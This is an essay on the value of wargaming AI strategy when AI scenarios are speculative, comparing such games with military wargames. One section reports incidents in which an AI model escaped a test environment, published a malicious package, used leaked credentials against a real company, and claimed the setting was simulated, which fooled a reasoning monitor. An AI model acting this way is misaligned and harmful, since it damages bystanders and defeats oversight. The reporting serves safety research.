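# The case for and against wargaming AI strategy, given how speculative AI scenarios are

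## What a wargame is and how the dispute over AI games began

A wargame is an exercise in which people take the roles of opposing actors, make decisions and face the consequences, without real forces or real stakes. Armies have used wargames for about two centuries to train officers and test plans; the Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz showed his to the General Staff in 1824. More recently the method has spread to AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about the development of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, date the first role-play of this kind to July 2017. Later examples include their own game, Intelligence Rising, and the Day After AGI exercises at RAND, an American policy research institute. People disagree about whether such games are useful when nobody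 knows how advanced AI will develop.

Writers on wargaming disagree about what counts as a wargame. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes several definitions. The one in the American military's joint planning manual covers any simulated "conflict or competition" whose players have to choose what to do and then deal with the results. Another, from Peter Perla's book *The Art of Wargaming*, limits the term to warfare. It also requires that events and players' decisions affect each other, which excludes briefings and films. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a broader definition than either, one that would include a single player dealing with a disaster. A game about AI companies and their regulators falls outside Perla's limit to warfare but can easily meet his other condition.

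Wargames all have much the same parts. Each player or team has a role, usually with a sheet that sets out its goals, its powers and what it will not do. The scenario is the starting situation together with any events the organisers have scripted. Players make moves, and someone or something then determines the results, a step wargamers call adjudication. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* distinguishes quantitative games, in which players pick from a fixed menu and the rules dictate the result, from qualitative games, in which players can attempt almost anything and a person judges what happens. Larger games often give that job to a "white cell", which *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) describes as a group of non-players who take in the teams' orders and build the situation for the next round.

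After a game ends, the players explain their decisions in a debrief. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, regard the debrief as essential to any analysis, because much of a game's value lies in how and why the players made those decisions. A run is one playing of a game from start to finish. Many AI games are tabletop exercises, which are wargames that last a few hours, consist mostly of discussion and are led by a facilitator.

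### One turn of an AI strategy game

An AI wargame might have four teams, representing two rival governments and a leading AI company in each country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set out a turn structure for this kind of game, in which teams choose two policy actions and decide how to allocate their research and development. Teams make their moves in secret and the facilitators resolve them all at once, so no team can wait to see what a rival does first.

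Suppose the facilitator opens the turn by announcing that the first country's company has built a system that can plan and run most of its own research. The teams confer separately. The first government uses one action to provide its company with cheap electricity and the other to publicly offer talks about safety inspections. The second government accepts the talks and uses its other action to order its spies to copy the new system. The first country's company assigns four fifths of its researchers to making the system more capable and one fifth to making it safe. Its rival splits its researchers evenly between the two and asks its government for protection from foreign competition.

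The facilitator then decides what happens. She might say that the theft succeeds on a five or a six, and roll a die. She may use a table to work out how far each company's research gets, converting effort into progress, with a chance of an accident that shrinks as safety work grows. No table is likely to cover whether the first government would still turn up to the talks if it found out about the spies, so she uses her judgement or asks the team playing it. Then she tells each team what it would plausibly know, which for the first government may not include the theft, and the next turn starts from there.

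Each of those rulings contains an assumption about the world. If a player needs a five or a six on one die to steal an AI system from a company that is guarding it, someone has assumed that the theft has a one-in-three chance of success. The game model is the full set of these assumptions, whether they are in the scenario, the rules or the facilitator's head. Two games can look identical to the players but have very different models.

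### Games that teach and games that answer a question

People run wargames for two broad purposes, which Panda and Reddie call pedagogical and analytical. In a teaching game, the organisers generally know the lesson in advance. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, counts among the simplest of these games classroom exercises of ten or fifteen minutes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Students have already heard the theory, and the game lets them see themselves fall into the dilemma. Longer role-plays, such as a civil war or a negotiation at the United Nations, leave more room for students to use what they know and teach one another. But Bartels warns that players may also learn something wrong and have it deeply reinforced by the experience of play, so she advises following these games with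 activities in which an instructor can correct it.

An analytic game is supposed to give its organisers new knowledge. Goldblum and Reddie distinguish exploratory games from games meant to answer a specific question. An exploratory game puts officials or experts into a situation and records what they discuss and choose, which can show what information a decision-maker would need or raise questions for further research. To answer a specific question, such as whether hypersonic weapons make nuclear war more likely, they would run the same crisis several times with the weapons and several times without them, assign players to the two versions at random, and compare how often somebody launches a nuclear first strike. They complain that people in the field play an exploratory game once and then treat the outcome as if it came from such an experiment. They write that a single run shows "a" potential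 future and gives no reason to think it the most likely one.

*Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, advice from War on the Rocks for officials who commission games, sets even more modest expectations. Broad questions tend to yield topics for later analysis, and focused ones tend to yield more specific hypotheses, which other people still have to test.

Bartels drew finer lines in her 2020 doctoral dissertation, which sorts games made to inform policy into four kinds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the same four:

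- A system exploration game brings together people who know different parts of a problem and draws out how they think the whole of it works.
- An alternative conditions game changes some circumstance between runs to see whether the players then decide differently.
- An innovation game asks players for courses of action that nobody has put forward yet.
- An evaluation game takes a plan that already exists and has players act it out, so that the organisers can judge how it would fare.

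The first two are about understanding a problem, and the other two are about what to do. RAND has also sorted games by the problem-solving step they serve: understanding the problem, generating solutions, evaluating them, or choosing one. The two schemes match fairly well.

The game with two governments and two companies could be any of the four types, depending on what the organisers change and what they record. If they invite chip engineers, diplomats and AI researchers mainly to find out where their views of an AI race conflict, they are exploring a system. If they play it six times with an inspection treaty in force and six times without, they are running an alternative conditions game. For a third type, they could ask the teams for ways out of the race that no government has tried. For the fourth, they could give the first government a draft law and watch how the companies respond, though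 the verdict on the law would depend heavily on the facilitator's rulings about what companies can get away with.

Innovation through wargaming takes the longest. Bartels traces the famous cases, including the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, to many runs with different scenarios, roles and rules. A permanent staff did research between games and passed ideas from one group of students to the next, over years and sometimes decades.

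### The 2022 exchange on LessWrong

The clearest statement of the dispute over AI games is a short one in the comments under Ryan Blough's forum post *Wargaming AGI development*. Blough published the post on 19 March 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about risks from advanced AI took place. In it, Blough suggested using wargames to explore how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though definitions differ.

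Blough had been reading the MIRI Conversations, a series of written debates from late 2021 named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He noticed that the debaters often offered a concrete situation to make a point, or demanded one from the other side. They were also asked for a story "full of implausibly concrete details" in which AGI arrives and things go well. He thought a wargame would be a good way to generate such stories.

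Blough's examples were military. In one, a war college class replayed the war between Athens and Sparta, and four of the five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although every player knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. Their reasons were sensible, since Persia was threatening Athens' wheat supply from the Black Sea and there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. But Blough was persuaded that the method would carry over to AGI because it is also used for future wars, where players have to reason about capabilities that do not exist. He described a game in which six student teams of about five people fought over Taiwan, Korea and Poland. Before the fighting, they had budgets of $200 billion to spend on a list of some 75 advantages. Every team invested heavily in hypersonic technology, and nobody wanted another aircraft carrier. The Americans spent a huge share of their money on quantum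 computing and got nothing for it.

Blough wanted an AGI game to have more investing and diplomacy and much less combat. National budgets would become funding for AI organisations, and military units would become researchers. Intelligence-gathering rules could represent how secretive the organisations were, and government regulation might work like the weather, or like a domestic legislature that creates events for the players to deal with. He knew of no military rule to borrow for what he called the alignment of researchers, organisations and governments, and could suggest only a general performance score. He acknowledged that his list might be entirely wrong and proposed, as one remedy, asking people who had thought about the subject for a long time to name the six to eight most important dimensions.

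A reader pointed him to Shahar Avin, one of Gruetzemacher's co-authors, who was already running games of this sort. The objection came from a commenter who was "a bit skeptical" about wargaming AI because the subject was so speculative, and who wrote that military wargames seemed much more grounded. A game model is grounded if somebody has checked its assumptions against real events, trials or measurements, though the commenter did not define the word. The commenter suggested that running many scenarios under different assumptions might help, but thought it seemed "incredibly hard" to design scenarios that would produce useful output, and did not say what would count as useful.

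Blough agreed that an AI wargame would be much more speculative than a military one, so its benefits would be different, but he thought it would still have some. As he saw it, a military wargame mostly makes players aware of the dimensions of a model that the military already has, and the game has some predictive power if that model is good. He thought nobody had a good model of AGI development, so a game about it would predict nothing "at this stage". It would instead generate plausible, concrete situations against which people could compare whatever models they did have.

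He did not address the idea of many scenarios in that reply, but it came up elsewhere in the thread under *Wargaming AGI Development*. Someone asked why quantum computing had been worth so much in the students' wargame. Blough could not say, because the published account left out the rule. He guessed that the designers had assumed a large advantage, perhaps perfectly secure communications and a 25 percent better chance of breaking into everyone else's. He wrote that designers of an AGI game would want to be able to vary assumptions like this.

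## The objection that AI scenarios are too speculative

The LessWrong commenter needed only three sentences to object to AI wargames. Written out in full, the argument seems to have four premises and a conclusion:

1. What a game shows depends on its game model.
2. A game informs strategy only if its model is grounded.
3. Military game models are grounded.
4. AI game models are not.
5. So AI games do not inform strategy.

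The commenter was more tentative, but this blunt version shows more clearly what a defender of AI games has to deny. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 4 alone. Premise 1 is the reason to believe premise 2, since results derived from assumptions can be no better than those assumptions. Premise 3 narrows the objection from wargames in general to AI wargames. If military models also turned out to be ungrounded, we would have to either stop trusting military games or accept that premise 2 is too strict.

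### How much the game model decides

The dice in Intelligence Rising are a good test of premise 1. Under the rules in the players' preparation slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game master rolls several six-sided dice for an action and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version in which each team has a limited supply of AI researchers, or "talent", and rolls one die for each unit of talent it assigns to a project.

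Suppose a company puts two units on a project, rolls a die for each, and needs only one success. If a die succeeds on a 5 or 6, both fail with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the project succeeds about 56 percent of the time. If the designer also counts a 4 as a success, each die fails half the time, both fail a quarter of the time, and the project succeeds 75 percent of the time.

The effect of that one change compounds over a game, because players have to unlock basic technologies before they can attempt advanced ones. The chance of three successes in a row is 17 percent when a project needs a 5 or a 6, but 42 percent when a 4 also counts. A company that wants at least a 90 percent chance of success on a single project has to commit six units of talent under the strict rule and four under the generous one. Players who make the same choices could therefore see AGI arrive in the fourth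 turn or not at all, and they might leave with opposite views about how much time governments have. The designer can't check which rule is right, because units of talent exist only in the game and nobody has a record of how often two of them produce a breakthrough.

Rules about winning and losing may matter even more. According to the slides, everyone loses if any team develops a transformative technology, such as AGI, without enough safety measures. Avin and colleagues report that cooperation on AI safety was often necessary for all their players to reach a good outcome. That may well be true in the real world, but a rule like the one in the slides would tend to produce the same finding even if it were false.

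Games without fixed rules depend on a model just as much, but the model is in the facilitator's head. For the first two years, Avin and colleagues ran unstructured games, in which players chose their own roles and could try anything. They acknowledge that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to keep that model sound by following AI research, and after each game they asked players to record any rulings they disagreed with. In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, press reports that somebody had built AGI, and China preparing to establish a small city on Mars. The facilitator had decided how technology progressed and what resulted from the presidents' actions, so the unemployment figure reflected the facilitator's judgment.

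Military games have this weakness too. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reviews the work of Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher who blames failed games partly on the belief that adjudicators are impartial, when in practice they are the dominant players. He recommends that analysts study adjudicators' behaviour as they do the other players'. An AI tabletop exercise may have only one adjudicator to study because, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, these games are often simple enough for one person to run.

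A game's design can also influence players in ways nobody intended. The map in SIGNAL, a research game about nuclear escalation, does not label any country as Russia. *Wargames as Data* (2023) reports that people still played the large nation at the top of the board as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, and used what they knew of both to choose a strategy. Players given a role sheet for an unnamed Chinese AI company would presumably do something similar.

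Premise 1 is weaker for players' arguments than for game outcomes, because the game model largely determines who reaches AGI first but has less influence on the arguments players make. Downes-Martin also blames failed games on analysts who treat players' decisions as the main product, when the reasoning behind them is more valuable. A player who explains why a company would hide a dangerous test result may be right regardless of later dice rolls.

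### Why grounding might be necessary

People usually defend premise 2 by arguing that a bad game looks a lot like a good one. Rubel (2006), who chaired the Wargaming Department at the US Naval War College, wrote in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that wargames can produce valid knowledge but can also produce "valid-looking garbage". He thought that each way of gaining knowledge has its own rules for telling error from truth. According to *Thumb on the scale*, a working group of the Military Operations Research Society similarly contrasted valid games with ones that look sound but mislead the person who has to act on them.

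*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) explains how this can happen when a computer adjudicates the game. Programmers have to assume how enemy ships and aircraft will respond to American forces, and the assumptions compound across thousands of platforms and several days of combat. The result looks scientific, and commanders may change a war plan to counter enemy behaviour that exists only in the software. A government could make the same mistake with an AI game if it based a policy on rival behaviour that the facilitator had made up.

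When a ruling is grounded in evidence, people can check it for mistakes. Somebody who doubts an adjudicator's ruling that a certain missile hits 60 percent of the time can look up the trials, but if a facilitator rules that spies steal an AI system one time in three, the players can only say whether it sounds right. Defenders of AI games answer that a game can inform people without forecasting anything, for instance by leading them to questions they had not thought to ask.

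Premise 3 needs a separate test. Compton and colleagues describe forums where military and scientific experts agree on the odds for common engagements, such as a ballistic missile against a ship, and record those odds in tables for adjudicators. But Compton and colleagues also call the data on future warfare "incomplete and speculative", which is much the same complaint the commenter made about AI.

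### Four meanings of "speculative"

The case for premise 4 depends on what someone means by calling an AI scenario speculative. The complaint could be about the capabilities of future AI systems, how those systems will behave, which actors will matter, or what effects those actors' actions will have. Evidence about one of these may not help with the others.

Nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do at a given date. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AI researchers had no consensus about the technology's long-term effects or how long they would take to arrive. Their game still had to follow a timetable. Each turn stood for one or two years and a game lasted four to eight turns, so the big changes had to come within 16 years at most. They acknowledged that this assumed fairly rapid progress and told the players so at every debrief. They chose this timetable partly for drama and partly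 because they did not think they could stage a realistic role-play of the politics of 2050 or 2100. The rules also set which technologies unlock which others, and that order could be wrong even if the dates were right.

It is also uncertain which organisations will matter for the future of AI. Avin and colleagues called this an open research question and noted that the list of candidates only gets longer. Over about 30 games, they tried many combinations, including health ministries, weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations, before settling on eight roles: a president and a defence chief each for the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Tencent and Alphabet. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies by 2026, did not exist when they published.

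Even a designer who got the capabilities and the cast right would not know what the players' actions would lead to. In the early games, players taxed technology companies or broke them up, lured researchers from one country to another, and interfered with each other's digital systems, and somebody had to rule on what happened next. In the thread under *Wargaming AGI Development*, Blough conceded that people would have to identify the important factors before they could study how those factors interact, and that they did not yet have a good grasp of "the space of variables". This problem is deeper than being unsure whether a 4 should count as a success, because a designer cannot assign any number to a variable they have never thought of.

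Military games already deal with uncertainty of these kinds, such as whether weapons will work and whether allies will come. In the student wargame that Blough described, Germany and two other NATO members would have stayed out of the fighting in Poland if the American team had not paid for a large diplomatic effort. The behaviour of AI systems has no close military counterpart. A missile can miss, but a wargame designer doesn't have to consider whether it will break into a bystander's computers to complete its task. The designer of an AI strategy game has to decide whether an advanced system does what its operators want. If it always obeys, the game is a contest between states and companies. If it may deceive the players, they also have to work out whether they can trust the system they are competing to build.

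### What has become measurable since 2022

Premise 4 was close to true in March 2022, when the commenter wrote. It is less true now, though how much less varies widely among these four unknowns.

Measurement of AI capabilities has improved the most. In 2022 a game designer had no common measure of how much work an AI system could do on its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since made one by timing people on a set of tasks and finding the longest ones that each model can usually complete. In METR's programming results, as listed by the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a human programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

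Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's staff access to internal data and employees for eleven weeks in 2026. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. The choice of data also matters, since a capability index for Anthropic's own models gave 1.9 and a calculation with every developer's models gave 1.4.

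A designer could now use these figures to defend a rule in which AI research speeds up as AI improves. But the range is wide enough that the low and high figures could easily produce different games. If the pace stayed constant over a game that covers four years, the low figure would give the players about five years of progress at the old rate, and the high figure would give them twelve.

Most wargame designers also cannot check METR's work, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff could design a game with a better-grounded model than a university or ministry could, since outsiders have to take METR's word.

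Writers who know the present rate still disagree about the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves them, less than a year away. He noted that the estimate had surprised many people, including the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Less than two weeks later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to reach a very different conclusion. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times longer than the data on real work at OpenAI supported, and 41 times longer than the data from Google supported. A wargame facilitator who had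 to decide what AI can do in 2028 could find a well-informed writer to support almost any answer.

AI scenarios are speculative partly because the best measurements of AI capability cover work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability from 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with less obvious right answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff, the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who carried out that work for METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that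 these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. AI strategy games rely heavily on this sort of judgement, because their players want to know whether an AI system could choose a research direction or advise a president.

The most surprising difference 2026 made was in the behaviour of AI systems. In 2022, a facilitator who announced that an AI company's model had escaped from a test and broken into a stranger's computers would have had to invent the details. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases, and mentions that OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by several of its own models nine days earlier. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and Claude could reach the internet.

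In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the record, altering the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger hints made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

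Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the situation and measured how often models were willing to take a severely harmful action. The rate was about 80 percent for Mythos 5 and about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates come from an experiment, unlike the odds for a research project, and a facilitator could turn them into dice rolls almost directly. On a six-sided die, a roll of 2 or higher is close to the rate for Mythos 5, and a 5 or 6 is close to the rate for the two newer models.

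They apply to a narrow situation, and the large drop between models suggests that they would not stay accurate for long. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about what they would do in a real system. The company's testing before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious, and it says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that represent how a model will behave in use. Anthropic has also revised its interpretation of the incidents. In July it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated, but after further analysis it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. In each of the four incidents, a single copy of a model was working on its assigned task, with no sign of coordination or of a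 goal of its own, so the incidents lend no direct support to a scenario in which many copies of an AI system secretly cooperate to gain power.

The actors in a near-future game are easier to identify than they used to be. Besides the AI companies and the two governments, such a game would probably need an outside evaluator such as METR and a public testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in August. It might also need a legislature, since METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September on incidents of this kind. These examples don't establish who will matter in 2035. A game about how a company handles a similar accident next year could now have a reasonably well-grounded model, but a game that runs from the present to AGI would go beyond the evidence after a turn or two.

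The least progress has been on the effects of actions. There is some evidence on technical precautions. Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth, and found that its new live monitors reliably would have. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A designer could use results like these to decide how much a company's safety spending achieves in the game. But much of an AI strategy game concerns treaties, regulation, espionage and sabotage, for which there are no such tests. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing the development of the most advanced AI, but if two teams in a game agreed to one, the facilitator would have to guess whether it would hold.

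## How well grounded military wargames are

How well grounded a military wargame is depends on its subject. Designers of games about a single engagement can use weapons tests and battle records. For a whole campaign, they have to fill the gaps in that evidence with guesses, and for a political or nuclear crisis, they have very few precedents of any kind. This variation matters because people who find AI wargames too speculative usually compare them with military games, which they assume are well grounded.

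### Single engagements

Georg von Reisswitz filled his rule tables with figures that the Prussian army had collected in the Napoleonic Wars and on field exercises. Umpires could look up how far troops would move over each kind of ground, at a march or at a gallop, and how casualties from gunfire decreased with distance. An officer who doubted a movement figure could check it by timing a battalion as it marched across a field.

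The Royal Navy had an even better check in the Second World War. At its Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool, a small staff replayed U-boat attacks on merchant convoys to work out how the escorts should respond. Escort captains learned the tactics there, used them at sea and reported back on what the submarines had done, so the unit had a good chance of discovering any false assumptions it had made about U-boats.

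Modern designers often start from the probability that a weapon hits its target. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, describe a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan they built for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. One rule covers Chinese supersonic cruise missiles fired at a group of American warships. They estimated from launches in the 1991 Gulf War that 15 percent would fail early. The ships fire two interceptors at each remaining missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of working, so both fail 9 percent of the time. Of the missiles that get past, 10 percent miss, and jamming and last-minute defences stop 70 percent of the others. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.09, 0.9 and 0.3 gives about 0.02, so roughly one missile in fifty hits a ship.

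The designers then added a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic mistake by the attacker and the same chance for the defender. They give the resulting average as 7.4 percent. In play, the players roll a 20-sided die once for every 25 missiles and look up the result in a table. On a 6 or lower, no missiles get through, and on a 20, the whole group of ships is lost.

Every step of that calculation has a source, but the answer may still be wrong. Cancian and colleagues cite a study of cruise missile attacks on warships since 1967, in which 34 of 124 missiles (27 percent) hit ships that were alert and defending themselves. That is more than three times the rate in their table. They judged their interceptor figure optimistic and played some of their games assuming that 25 percent of missiles hit. This raises the expected number of hits from a salvo of 25 missiles from about two to about six.

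Weapons tests can mislead designers even more. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that two American air-to-air missiles, the AIM-7 and the AIM-9, would hit 71 and 65 percent of the time. The Americans trusted those figures enough to design the F-4 fighter without guns. In combat the missiles hit only 9 and 15 percent of the time, and the Americans had to add guns. Classified tests of a later version, the AIM-9J, projected a hit rate of 92 percent, but analysts after the war estimated that it was 13 percent.

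Some designers of professional games also ignore available evidence. In Assassin's Mace, which American war colleges use for teaching, an American F-35 and a Chinese J-20 each destroy the other on a roll of 7 or higher on a 12-sided die, so half of all attacks succeed. Cancian and colleagues point out that in most wars air forces have lost less than 1 percent of their aircraft per sortie, and only about 2 percent in the Battle of Britain. The two figures measure slightly different things, since many sorties never lead to a duel, but the gap is very large. Cancian and colleagues could spot this problem because a historical record exists, but nobody could check a rule about how quickly two units of AI talent produce a breakthrough in the same way.

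### The CSIS game about Taiwan

A campaign game combines many rules of this kind. The CSIS team set its invasion in 2026. Each turn represented about three and a half days, and most runs lasted around six turns. The designers estimated how fast China could land troops by studying the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, though they acknowledge that there have been too few such landings for statistical confidence. They used only public information and wrote rules for as much as possible so that umpires would rarely have to use their own judgement.

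They played the base case, which combined the assumptions they thought most likely, three times. In two runs, the Chinese troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days without taking a major city. In the third, China captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it from using the port, and its position was hopeless by the 21st day. The defenders destroyed at least 90 percent of the Chinese amphibious fleet in all three runs.

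The defenders suffered heavy losses to achieve this. In each of the three runs, the United States lost two aircraft carriers, 7 to 20 other large warships, and 168 to 372 aircraft. About nine tenths of the aircraft the defenders lost were hit on the ground by Chinese missiles. Taiwan lost all 26 of its large warships and about half of its air force. China had around 7,000 casualties on land and lost another 15,000 soldiers at sea. Most of the roughly 30,000 survivors on the island would probably have become prisoners.

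The team played the other runs with different assumptions. The table gives the average losses that Cancian and colleagues report. Some totals differ slightly between chapters, so the figures are approximate.

| | Base case | Assumptions that favour China | Assumptions that favour the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 18 or 19 | 2 |
| US combat aircraft lost | 270 | 484 | 200 |
| US ships lost | 17 | 14 | 8 |
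| Japanese combat aircraft lost | 112 | 161 | 90 |
| Japanese ships lost | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| Chinese combat aircraft lost | 155 | 327 | 18 |
| Chinese ships lost | 138 | 113 | 129 |

China did not clearly win any of these runs, though many of those that favoured it ended in stalemate. It did win when Taiwan had to fight alone, taking the whole island in ten weeks. It also won an extreme scenario that the designers considered unlikely, where Japan stayed neutral and the United States could not use its bombers effectively.

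The CSIS game is about as well grounded as a public campaign game gets, but large parts of it are still guesses. One of the most important guesses was that the JASSM-ER, an American missile made for targets on land, had some ability to hit moving ships. The United States had only about 450 of its best long-range anti-ship missile, and the American players used them all within a week in every base run. The assumption about the JASSM-ER let them fire thousands more missiles at the Chinese fleet in the base case. The public evidence for it was unclear, and the team realised how much the results depended on it only after playing several times.

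The designers had even less evidence for new kinds of weapon. They found no historical evidence on how well cyberattacks or anti-satellite weapons work in a major war, so they assumed both were moderately effective. The American players could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce the number of troops China shipped by 20 percent for one turn. That 20 percent is about as well grounded as a facilitator's ruling that spies have a one-in-three chance of stealing an AI system.

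Political choices were mostly inputs to the game. The designers decided in advance whether Taiwan would resist, whether the United States would join the war and whether Japan would let American aircraft fly from its bases. They concluded that American support for Taiwan and access to Japanese bases had an especially large effect on the outcome, and warned that everything else is futile if Taiwan surrenders before American forces can act. The game therefore gives a fairly well-grounded account of how the fighting might go after governments make a particular set of choices, but very little evidence about which choices they would make.

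The Pentagon's games about the same war are classified, but public descriptions suggest that China does much better in them. Cancian and colleagues can only guess why. Many of the classified games are seminars in which a panel uses its own judgement to rule on each move, and many cover only the first few days, when the United States is weakest. Designers may also give China abilities it has never demonstrated, to be on the safe side.

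Before the Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties. The models used accurate data on weapons, but the modellers assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as competently as Soviet ones. Private commentators who looked at Israel's Six-Day War of 1967 expected fewer casualties. About 150 Americans died in battle and fewer than 500 were wounded, so the models had predicted at least 30 times the actual number.

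### Political and nuclear crises

Political choices became harder to keep out of the game when CSIS turned from an invasion of Taiwan to a blockade. *Lights Out*, its later study based on 26 games, concluded that any blockade would create pressure to escalate that both sides would find hard to contain. Wargame designers cannot learn from a missile test how a government would respond to such pressure.

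A crisis game is entirely about those responses. The players represent presidents, ministers and generals deciding whether to threaten, negotiate or attack, and the organisers want to know how far they will go. Nobody can compare the result of a game about nuclear war with a real case, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

Two famous games had very different outcomes. In September 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling ran a series for American officials about a crisis over Berlin, and he and his colleagues had trouble getting the players to start a fight. In June 1983, the Pentagon held a much larger game called Proud Prophet, in which the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly took part. It ended in a nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people, according to Paul Bracken, a strategist who was involved. The scenarios, players and plans all differed, and there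 is no way to tell from history whether leaders are as reluctant to fight as the first game suggests or limited war is as likely to escalate as the second suggests.

### Games that real wars tested

Some forecasts from military wargames can be checked against a later war. The best-known success comes from the US Naval War College, where students repeatedly gamed a war with Japan between the world wars. In the 1920s, many American planners expected to send the fleet straight across the Pacific and win in a few big battles. When students tried this, it routinely failed because the Japanese side held out until the American fleet had exhausted itself, then counter-attacked. The games suggested a long war of attrition in which the United States would need bases in the western Pacific to supply and repair its ships. The war it fought from 1941 was much like that.

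Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college in 1960 that so many people had played the war there, in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was praising the college to its face 15 years after the war, and some things clearly had surprised the navy, such as the long range of Japanese torpedoes and the poor performance of American ones. If students play a war in enough different ways, one version is likely to resemble what happens, but an officer in 1935 could not have known which. The navy also gave up its plan for a quick advance, so the war never tested the forecast that such an advance would fail.

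The Japanese navy's game before the Battle of Midway is the standard example of how umpires can distort a wargame. In May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In the game, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the presiding officer, cut the hits to three and kept the *Akagi* afloat. He later let the *Kaga* return for the next phase of the game. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers in the actual battle.

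The story illustrates wishful thinking, but it is less clear that the umpire was right and Ugaki wrong. In the real battle, the bombers that flew from Midway did not hit a single carrier. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki's figure for how often land-based bombers hit moving ships was closer to what happened than the dice result. His mistake was to let the officers go on without asking what they would do if they lost two carriers for any reason.

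In September 1964, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran SIGMA II-64, a game in which senior officials and officers tried out a gradually increasing bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The team playing North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South despite the bombing. *Role Playing* (2020), which draws on the journalist David Halberstam, describes what appears to be this game or one very like it. In that account, the officers found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was better than either. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

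SIGMA may be the strongest evidence among these games that wargames can predict events, even though its model had little grounding. The players had no record of how Hanoi responded to American bombing, so they relied on their judgement of what its leaders wanted. But it is hard to give the game sole credit, since some American intelligence analysts had also concluded, without a wargame, that bombing would not work.

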